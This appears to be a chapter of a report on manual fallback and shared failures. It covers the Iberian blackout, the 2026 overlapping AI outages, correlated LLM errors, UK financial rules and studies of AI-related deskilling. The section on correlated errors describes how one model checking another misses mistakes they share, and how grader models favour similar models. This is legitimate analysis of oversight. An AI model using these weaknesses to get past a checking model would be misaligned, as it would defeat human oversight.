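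The investigators attributed the blackout to several causes. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spain had too little reactive power control, and what it had was poorly coordinated or too slow. Several large conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they were supposed to. Spain also let the voltage on its 400 kV lines rise to 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, which left little or no margin. Protective devices disconnected some plants even sooner than the rules allowed. The investigators' simulations suggested that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the collapse, but more inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators) would not have.

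ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) does not list AI among the causes. The collapse is still evidence about automation, because automatic devices disconnected the plants. Each device protected its own plant from high voltage, but the combined disconnections brought down the grid. The devices did not have to be intelligent, or even faulty, for this to happen.

People could do almost nothing in those 84 seconds. At 12:32, operators had connected about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity. Connecting the rest would have lowered the voltage, but staff had to choose which reactors to connect and switch them in by hand. Bialek notes that about half of the reactors in France can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly. The Spanish operator had also told another conventional power station to connect, but it could not connect in time.

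The automatic defences did not stop the collapse either. They disconnected customers, which helps when generation is too low, but the problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers raised the voltage further because it also removed equipment that absorbed reactive power. But the investigators found that blocking the disconnections would not have saved the grid.

The human decisions that could have prevented the blackout came earlier. A generator in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before the blackout, and another had replaced it overnight. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, says the Spanish operator carried out security checks that morning and decided that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Other decisions, including the rule that kept wind and solar plants from responding to voltage, were made years before.

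Even a well-staffed manual fallback cannot prevent a failure this fast. It can only help with the recovery, which in Spain took more than 600 times as long as the collapse. Manual fallback would have the same limit in an AI failure that spread in seconds. A person watching the system with authority to intervene would provide some protection against a slow failure, but hardly any against one this fast.

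### Starting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start. A gas or coal station needs it to run pumps, fans and control systems before it can generate any. A nuclear station needs electricity even when shut down, because the fuel still has to be cooled. Four of Spain's seven reactors were generating when the grid collapsed. According to Spain's nuclear regulator, diesel generators start automatically when a plant's outside supply fails (CSN, 2026). For the next few hours, the nuclear plants could not help restart the grid and needed it to restore their outside supply.

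A *black start* means starting a power station without outside electricity. Hydro plants are well suited to it because the water behind the dam already stores energy, and a battery or small diesel generator can supply enough power to open the gates and start the turbine. Operators then connect the plant to a short stretch of line and a few customers, which together form an island.

Small changes in demand can destabilize a small island. European grids run at 50 cycles a second. This frequency falls when customers use more power than the generators supply and rises when they use less. An extra 5 MW of demand is negligible on the whole European grid, but it is a tenth of the load on an island supplying 50 MW. Portuguese operators therefore reconnected customers in steps of about 5 MW, then 10 and 30 MW, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*. Portugal had been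 using about 5,800 MW before the blackout, excluding the pumps that refill its reservoirs. Restoring all of this demand in 30 MW steps would take almost 200 steps. Going faster risked another collapse, and some islands did collapse again.

Joining two islands is also delicate. Both may be running at close to 50 cycles a second, but one may be at the top of its cycle when the other is at the bottom. Connecting them at that moment could cause a huge current that damages equipment. Operators therefore adjust the generators until the voltage, frequency and timing of the cycles match before closing the switch. The combined island can reconnect more at a time, so restoration speeds up, as it does in the earlier model when restored systems help to repair the rest.

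A line from a working grid provides power and a steady frequency, so operators can skip much of this. ENTSO-E (2025) reported that the first line from France was live again at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse. The connection to Morocco followed at 13:04 and a second one to France at 13:35. Operators in Spain extended supply inwards from these lines while hydro plants started islands elsewhere. Eight islands were running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest.

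Several other attempts failed. In Galicia, Cantabria, Toledo, Andalusia and parts of Asturias and the eastern coast, operators could not restore supply from local plants and had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Portugal had black-start contracts with two power stations, the Castelo do Bode hydro plant and the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant, but the contracts did not ensure a quick restart. PAC World reports that the Portuguese operator called on the plants at 12:35 and 12:43. After failed attempts, the two islands were running only at 16:11 and 17:26.

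Portugal had no outside supply until 18:36, when operators reconnected a line from Spain. Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. Customers often got power back later than the substations that served them. At 22:00, for example, the Spanish operator had restored 62 per cent of its substations but only 43 per cent of demand. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, reported that 99.95 per cent of demand was restored by 07:00.

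Portugal's first six hours show that a country can begin to restart its grid alone. If France and Morocco had also lost power, Spain could probably have done the same, since several of its electrical islands stayed stable. But it would have lost its earliest and steadiest sources of power, and the areas where black starts failed would have had to wait for another island to grow large enough to reach them. The 16 hours it took to restore Spain's grid are therefore a poor estimate of recovery time after a failure that affects every country at once.

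Protective devices disconnected France's lines to Spain at 12:33:21, which helped keep the collapse from spreading to France. Eleven minutes later, France began helping to restart the Spanish grid. But if a common cause, such as a faulty AI update, had already disabled control systems in Spain, France and Morocco, all three grids would have lost power even with the lines disconnected.

Restoration was also slower because other systems had failed. Power Magazine reports that voice communications broke down at local distributors and generating companies, but the national grid operators' kept working. Danziger and Barabási measured the same dependence between systems during repairs after storms. Small solar installations also complicated restoration because operators could neither see nor control many of them. When these reconnected on their own, they could upset the balance between supply and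 demand in a small, isolated section of the grid.

### Batteries, fuel and deaths

Many mobile phone masts ran out of power before the grid came back. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* gives the battery life of Portuguese 4G and 5G masts as two to eight hours, and the blackout lasted about ten hours for many customers. In Spain, users lost signal in waves as batteries of different sizes ran down. Kehoe (2025), in *How Spain’s Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse*, found that about 12 per cent of users on the worst-affected network had no signal after two hours. Between 21:00 and 22:00, more than half of users in large parts of the country had no signal.

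The differences between companies were larger in Portugal. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) reports that the share of customers without a signal peaked at just over 16 per cent for MEO, which had large batteries at many of its masts, and at almost 70 per cent for Vodafone. On the newest network, DIGI, it passed 90 per cent within four hours and stayed high for more than a day. All four companies saved power by switching off 5G, which uses more electricity, and giving priority to calls and texts. In the model's terms, they reduced d to lengthen the buffer, much as NATS did by restricting flights. But traffic rose as capacity fell, because people whose home internet had failed were turning to their phones.

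Generators can run longer than batteries, but only if someone delivers fuel. MEO said refuelling its generators was a bottleneck and that it had to ask the civil protection authorities for help, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency*. Portugal's emergency services use a separate radio network with 550 base stations but only about two dozen mobile generators, too few to keep the stations running as their batteries ran out. FM radio had no apparent failures. It needs few transmitters to cover the country, and the main ones have their own generators. However, FM only broadcasts, so people could hear instructions but could not use it to call an ambulance.

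Portugal's telecoms regulator found that emergency calls still got through where at least one mobile network was working, but that access from fixed lines was severely restricted (Lusa, *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts*, 2025). *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that some Spanish ambulance services had old VHF radios to fall back on, but that staff rarely used them and often did not know how they worked. None of Spain's ambulance services had a plan for a blackout.

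Hospitals had generators, but after about five hours major Portuguese hospitals reported dangerously low fuel. *When the lights went out* (Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca et al., 2025) describes police escorting fuel lorries through streets jammed because the traffic lights were out. Most petrol stations in Spain could not pump fuel without electricity. The hospitals' backup power therefore lasted beyond five hours only because lorries, drivers and fuel depots were still available and the authorities had decided to supply hospitals first.

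Water failed sooner in some places. The electric pumps stopped in several Portuguese hospitals, which made dialysis impossible. Older buildings and those on high ground had the most trouble. By the eighth hour, the authorities were making contingency plans for the wider water supply. Smaller clinics without generators risked losing vaccines and insulin, and some in the north moved their stock to a supermarket's refrigerators.

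Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of these involved makeshift substitutes for electric light, heat or power, which can cause fires and carbon monoxide poisoning. At least one person died after a home ventilator stopped.

The full toll was probably higher. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared deaths with the number expected from earlier years, allowing for temperature and public holidays. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half. An earlier estimate by García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, was similar, at 147, but its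 range included zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in Portugal, and none in Spain over the whole week. That may be because some of those who died were so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

These deaths occurred in mild weather and after only a few hours without power. Scaling them up would not give a reliable estimate for a longer blackout, because many buffers were close to running out when the power returned, and a second day could have been much worse. The investigators recommended that grid operators and important generators have at least 24 hours of communications that work without public networks. A Portuguese parliamentary group proposed 72 hours of backup energy for critical infrastructure (Lusa's *Working group calls for 72-hour energy autonomy after a blackout* (2026)). That is more than four times the length of this blackout, but a small part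 of an outage lasting months.

### Closing breakers by hand

In Ukraine, crews restored power after a cyberattack without using their computers. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the devices that connected the control rooms to the substations, so staff could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. The control systems took much longer to repair, and the distributors ran parts of their networks manually in the meantime.

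This is a good example of high fallback capacity in a critical function. It worked because the breakers could still be operated by hand, people knew how to do it, and there were few substations. The Spanish transmission grid has about 680. Suppose a crew needs two hours to reach each one and do the switching. A hundred crews could visit them all in about 14 hours, but 20 crews would need almost three days. By then the batteries at most phone masts would be flat, and the control room might have no way to tell the crews where to go next. As with Waymo's remote staff, a utility that cut its field crews would notice the difference only in a failure like this.

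The evidence from Iberia is mixed on whether modern grids keep this ability. Operators rebuilt two national grids within a day, so they clearly had the necessary skills. But the failed black starts and the trouble with unstable islands suggest that they had too little practice under realistic conditions. In two voluntary recommendations, the investigators called for realistic black-start tests at least every three years and joint exercises for grid operators, distributors and large users. The exercises are meant to prevent misunderstandings, for example over which power station sets an island's frequency.

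The investigators also recommended more automation. They wanted shunt reactors to connect automatically, because people had been too slow to connect them, and they wanted wind and solar plants to respond to voltage wherever possible. This is consistent with asking for more drills, because machines are better at preventing a collapse that takes seconds, but recovery takes hours and people still do much of it. Better prevention makes real recoveries rarer, however, so staff would get nearly all their practice from drills, and a utility under pressure to cut costs might see little reason to pay for them.

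AI seems to have had a limited role in grid control rooms at the time of the blackout. Ricardo Bessa, a power systems researcher at the Portuguese institute INESC TEC, said people often suggest AI for managing such events, but large collapses are too rare to provide enough training data and can unfold faster than an AI model responds. Faster models may solve the speed problem. The lack of data is harder to fix, because this was Europe's first blackout from high voltage, and no system could have learned about it from past cases. Bessa proposed combining AI with the physical equations of the grid and using it to run simulations and advise operators. If such a system failed, staff could still operate the grid, at least until they had come to rely on its advice.

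Neither outage tested the hardest case, in which operators lose both the live grid and their control systems. The crews in Ukraine had lost their control systems, but the national grid was still live, so they could restore power by closing breakers. In Iberia the grid was dead, but the national operators still had their control rooms and could talk to each other. If an AI failure caused both losses, crews would have to start islands, balance them and join them by hand, with no central picture of the grid and no neighbouring grid to supply the first line. A grid operator could get some idea of how long that would take by running one of the recommended exercises with the control software switched off.

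## The AI outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT all failed within 80 minutes of each other. Outages at one of these companies are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Many businesses plan to switch to one of these services if another fails, but that plan would not have worked for part of that morning.

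### Three companies, three explanations

The times below are Pacific. Most come from the companies' own updates, reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) and a report by WIRED.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 | Several Claude models start returning errors |
| 6:30 | Grok goes down on all its platforms |
| 6:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
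| 7:43 | A routing error cuts some users off from ChatGPT |
| 8:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
| 8:25 | Only two Claude models still have raised error rates |
| 9:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 9:55 | OpenAI closes its incident |
| 10:05 | SpaceXAI closes its incident |

Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue but did not say whose infrastructure. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. OpenAI blamed the routing error, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a further period of errors listed on the company's status page. That may be why OpenAI did not close the incident until more than an hour and a half after the fix.

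In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from 7:43 to 9:16. If ChatGPT's outage ended with the 8:17 fix, the overlap was only 34 minutes. The overlap also varied by customer, because most Claude models had recovered by 8:25 and the routing error affected only some ChatGPT users.

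### Rented computers and displaced users

Nobody has established a common cause for the three outages. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were running normally. Shared cloud and network providers like these are usually suspected when several online services fail together. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open both a coincidence and a shared dependency that public status pages don't show.

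Claude and Grok may share a point of failure in SpaceX's Memphis data centres, called Colossus. Anthropic rents computers there for $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them. Claude's errors and Grok's outage began seven minutes apart, close enough for one power failure to have caused both.

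About a week later, the technology news site The Information reported that construction work had accidentally disrupted a power line to the Memphis site. 杨, in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, summarised the story and added that, according to SpaceX, the failure affected tenants including Anthropic and Google. But Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, gives October 2026 as the start of Google's lease. Either Google had early access or the list of affected tenants is unreliable, which would also make it weaker evidence that Anthropic was affected.

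A shared power failure is still the most likely explanation for the overlap between Claude and Grok. Two days before the outage, Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock In Focus* cited a report that SpaceX had built its data centres so fast that some ran for months without backup power and cooling. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the company later warned investors that its other sites might not be able to cover the loss of a large one. A shortfall in capacity would fit what customers saw, as the larger Claude models failed while the smaller Sonnet 5 had only brief trouble shortly after 9.

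Anthropic's reliance on SpaceX has grown since then. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computers, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

None of this explains the ChatGPT outage. Some users on the social network X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would make the third failure part of a cascade. The timing is consistent with this, since ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after the others', but there is almost no other evidence. A routing error can also overload a service without any new users. In July 2026, OpenAI traced a 40-minute ChatGPT outage to a change that had sent far too much traffic to a small part of its capacity.

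The sizes of the services also count against this theory. Suppose that Claude and Grok together have a fifth as many users as ChatGPT, and that half of them switch when their own service fails. ChatGPT's load would rise by only 10 per cent. If ChatGPT failed first and half its users switched, the load on the other two would rise to three and a half times its normal level. ChatGPT did fail first in June 2024, and Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity had outages the same morning, although Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) suggests the cause was a wider infrastructure problem rather than a rush of users.

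ChatGPT's disruption may have coincided with the other September outages by chance. OpenAI published explanations of at least three disruptions in July 2026. Suppose ChatGPT has one two-hour disruption a week, always during the week's 50 busiest hours, when most people are logged on and engineers are making changes. The chance that it overlaps a given three-hour outage in those hours is about (3 + 2)/50, or 10 per cent. With one disruption a month, the chance is between 2 and 3 per cent. Claude and Grok also have outages fairly often, so an overlap like this one should happen occasionally even if the outages are unrelated.

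### What stopped, and who could manage without it

Claude's website failed, as did the programming interface that other companies use to build Claude into their products. Programmers lost access to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and edit software. The outage affected 15 parts of ChatGPT, including login, search and voice, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The number in the title counts complaints to the tracking site Downdetector, so it is a poor measure of how many people lost access.

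The coding tool Cursor also had problems, which its maker blamed on Grok and Claude. Cursor uses models from several companies, which should have given it some protection, but two of its suppliers were down at once.

Other AI services kept working. Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now* found no complaints from Perplexity's users. Some people had trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage.

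None of these accounts describes a failure of power, water, payments or emergency services. The most likely reason is that organisations in 2026 still use these models mostly for work that can wait a few hours. The lack of such reports is weak evidence, though, because technology reporters might never hear about a clinic or control room that coped without a useful tool for two hours. A three-hour outage also tests only functions with a buffer shorter than three hours.

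Figures on business use suggest broad but mostly shallow dependence. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in 2026, but more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent used it daily. The daily figure better indicates how much work a morning's outage could interrupt, but it does not measure how well people could work without AI. A programmer who uses Claude Code every day may work at half speed without it, while a customer service department that has replaced its staff with a chatbot may not be able to answer anyone during an outage.

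An AI company whose engineers use its own models to find faults would lose some of its repair capacity whenever those models went down. All three companies restored service within four hours, so any such loss was small enough to work around. Telephones and the wider internet were also still working, as in the NATS failure.

### Counting shared faults

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how likely it is that several backup pumps or generators will fail together. One of their simplest tools, the beta-factor model, works for AI services too. Let p be the chance that a service is down at any given moment, and let b be the fraction of its downtime that comes from causes it shares with the others. The chance that three services are all down is then about

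b·p + [(1 − b)p]³.

The first term covers the shared causes, which stop all three services at once, and the second covers three separate faults that happen to overlap. If p is 1 per cent, each service is down for about 88 hours a year, which gives the following results.

| Shared fraction (b) | Chance that all three are down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 seconds |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 6 minutes |
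| 1% | 1 in 9,900 | 53 minutes |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 hours |

Raising b from zero to 10 per cent makes a joint failure about a thousand times more likely, even though the reliability of each service does not change.

Adding a fourth provider does little to reduce downtime from shared causes. If b is zero, a fourth service cuts the joint downtime from 32 seconds a year to about a third of a second. If b is 10 per cent and the new provider shares the same causes, the joint downtime stays at 8.8 hours a year.

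The number of services that share the cause also matters. Suppose that Claude and Grok share a tenth of their downtime because of the Memphis data centre, while ChatGPT's faults are independent. All three are then down together for about 6 minutes a year, 11 times as long as if all their faults were independent. For a customer with access to all three, a data centre that serves two of them is therefore a much smaller problem than a supplier that serves all three.

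Customers may never have heard of such a supplier. On 23 July 2026 a maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted network traffic across a whole region. OpenAI (2026) reported that service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against attack caused a second wave of disruption, which extended the incident to nearly seven hours. If rivals had used the same provider in that region, they could have failed too, and the defences could have slowed their recovery.

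Nobody outside these companies can estimate b reliably. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers cannot judge how concentrated their risk is when suppliers don't explain overlapping failures. The formula also leaves out users who switch to another service when one fails. They can bring down a second provider that shares no equipment or software with the first, so a low b does not guarantee a low chance of joint failure.

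### Different models, the same mistake

Models can also fail together by giving the same wrong answer, which is harder to notice than an outage. Separate data centres don't protect against this, because the fault lies in what the models have learned.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how common this is by comparing the answers of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies and architectures.

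The 60 per cent is the rate at which the two models agree when both are wrong, and does not measure how often both are wrong. We would expect some agreement, because exam writers make certain wrong answers more tempting than others.

Mistakes in the answer keys are a bigger complication. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors. When the key is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their recorded errors, so the best models would appear to make increasingly similar mistakes even if their real mistakes were unrelated.

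Other research suggests that the similarity is at least partly real. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a measure that allows for how often accurate models would agree by chance, and still found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It also found that models grading answers favoured models similar to themselves. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, and found that different companies' models often responded in strikingly similar ways. Similar answers are not necessarily bad, but this result makes it harder to dismiss the correlation as a quirk of multiple-choice exams.

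This matters most to organisations that have one model check another. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the checker errs independently on a tenth of all decisions and picks at random among three wrong options, the checker repeats about 3 of the 100 mistakes. The other 97 show up as disagreements. But if the checker is wrong on half of the decisions that the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those, about 30 mistakes get through. The half is an invented figure, but the example shows how a second model can be accurate overall and still be a poor check.

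Shared errors also lengthen recovery. A utility that finds a dangerous fault in one model would normally switch to another. If the other models make the same mistake, the utility has to wait for a corrected model or use its manual fallback.

### How much a second provider helps

Using several providers is the most commonly proposed remedy, and it works well for ordinary outages. A second company's model runs on different software, so it avoids the problem NATS had when one flaw stopped both of its identical computers. If Claude alone had failed on 3 September, a customer with a working connection to ChatGPT would have lost little.

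Ticong points out that a program built for one company's model will not switch to another unless engineers have set that up beforehand, and that coding tools may stay down until someone reroutes them. She suggests removing the main model for a while on an ordinary day to see whether staff can finish the same task without asking for new access or rewriting their instructions. An organisation that has never tried this does not really know how much work it could do on a backup.

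The second provider also needs enough spare capacity for all the customers who switch to it. Suppose three companies of equal size each run at 70 per cent of capacity. If one fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, each would need 105 per cent of its capacity. They could absorb the load only if they normally kept a third of their computers idle, and companies that pay billions of dollars a month for computing have little reason to do that. The same problem occurred within one company in July 2026, when OpenAI lost one regional copy of a database during maintenance and the remaining copies could not handle the full workload. A backup plan that works for one customer may therefore fail when thousands use it at once.

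Customers that want independent AI suppliers would also have to check which companies and buildings those suppliers depend on. Amazon and Google rent computers to Anthropic while selling AI models of their own, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes Anthropic's warning that they could favour their own products. Two rival models may also run in the same building, so customers would need to know where each model runs and what happens when the power fails there.

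The outages of 3 September would not have affected a model running on a company's own machines. Companies can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network, and run a small one for essential tasks. It would be less capable than the best commercial models and might make some of the same mistakes as larger models. If a bad update disabled it, the company might have to repair each machine on site, as CrowdStrike's customers did.

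Using several providers is therefore worth paying for as protection against outages, but it should be given much less weight as protection against shared errors. The best check on shared errors is something that works differently, such as a physical limit on what a pump can do, a simple program with fixed rules, or a person who can still do the job.

### Limits on disruption in UK finance

British financial regulators have gone further than most in making firms plan for these failures. Since the end of March 2025, they have required banks, insurers and other large firms to be able to keep disruption to each important service within its impact tolerance, the maximum tolerable disruption described earlier. Each firm sets its own limits, but the regulators, mainly the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, can challenge any that seem too generous.

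The September outages would have been a weak test of whether a bank could cope without AI. A bank that had no fallback for a service but allowed it one day of disruption would have stayed within that limit, because the AI companies repaired the fault in time. To find out whether it could cope, the bank would have to rehearse an outage longer than its limit, with its second provider also down.

The rules apply to each firm separately, so a hundred banks could each have a sound plan to move to the same second provider, which might not have the capacity to take them all. In 2023 Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The regulators can then require the company to test its services, report serious incidents and manage the risks from its own suppliers.

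The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers and urged it to act on the major AI and cloud companies. The European Union's financial supervisors had already designated 19 technology suppliers under a similar law in November 2025. These included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

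Many banks buy AI models through the large cloud platforms, so the Treasury could cover part of the risk by designating those platforms. That would not cover the data centre in Memphis, which supplies Anthropic directly. If the Treasury designated Anthropic itself, the company would have to show the regulators how it would keep serving British banks after losing that site.

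## Endoscopists who worked with AI, and the loss of human skill

A manual fallback depends on people who can still do the work. Their skill after long reliance on AI is hard to judge because the AI is normally switched on. Four Polish clinics made it possible to check, since the AI system they installed for colonoscopies in late 2021 ran on some days and not on others.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the video screen. Hospitals judge endoscopists largely by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

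In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

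### Longer lists and different patients

The system switched on or off according to the date, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. But nobody randomised the relevant comparison, between the months before and after, and other things changed between the two periods.

Workload changed the most. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors might have found less because they were tired or hurried. The best check would be withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, but the researchers had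 no data on it.

The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59, and endoscopists found growths in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over but only 15 per cent of younger ones. If the share of older patients had dropped by five percentage points, that alone would have cut the detection rate by about one point. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and most of the fall in the detection rate remained. They did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined, so they could not adjust properly for the reason for the examination.

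After AI was introduced, the detection rate in examinations that used it was 25.3 per cent. This was lower than the doctors' rate before they had AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Heavier workloads or lower-risk patients would explain the lower rate, since they would affect examinations both with and without AI. Deskilling would also explain it, if the AI made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost.

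*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the study's other measures, which did not fall significantly. This is only half convincing, because the average number of adenomas per examination also fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and narrowly missed statistical significance. However, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about six per 100 examinations. So if the doctors did lose some skill, it probably affected mainly their detection of smaller growths.

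Budzyń and Romańczyk at first told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In a more cautious reply to critics, published in the same journal in December 2025, they described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to find out whether the effect was real.

### Skill after the AI had gone

A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested this more closely. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the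 seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. An earlier eye-tracking experiment found that endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was marking the screen, perhaps because they were waiting for the marks. A doctor could presumably unlearn that habit fairly quickly. But the AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

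A Japanese study is also reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in performance in examinations without AI over three years at one hospital. However, the endoscopists also gained three years of practice, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. The researchers later wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* that studies of deskilling differed too much for firm conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

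In a sudden AI failure, staff would start out like the Polish doctors, used to help they no longer had. If the Norwegian result holds more widely, they would recover over the following weeks or months. Even if AI caused the whole Polish decline, those doctors kept 79 per cent of their earlier detection rate. NATS staff, by contrast, could enter only 7 or 8 per cent of the usual flight plans by hand, mostly because there were too few people and terminals. For experienced staff, then, loss of skill seems to threaten fallback capacity less than a shortage of people does.

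### Programmers who finished the task without learning it

People who start their careers with AI have no earlier skill to return to. In a randomised experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) tested how well such people learn. They recruited 52 mostly junior software developers who regularly used the programming language Python but did not know Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could produce the complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

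The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, which means working out why a piece of code fails. The developers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Engineers also need this skill when an automated system breaks, so a generation that never learned it would lower the independent repair share.

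Some people in the AI group learned as much as those who worked without AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant. Anthropic published the size of each of these smaller groups.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
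| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The developers who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI, and were no slower. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the developers who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with.

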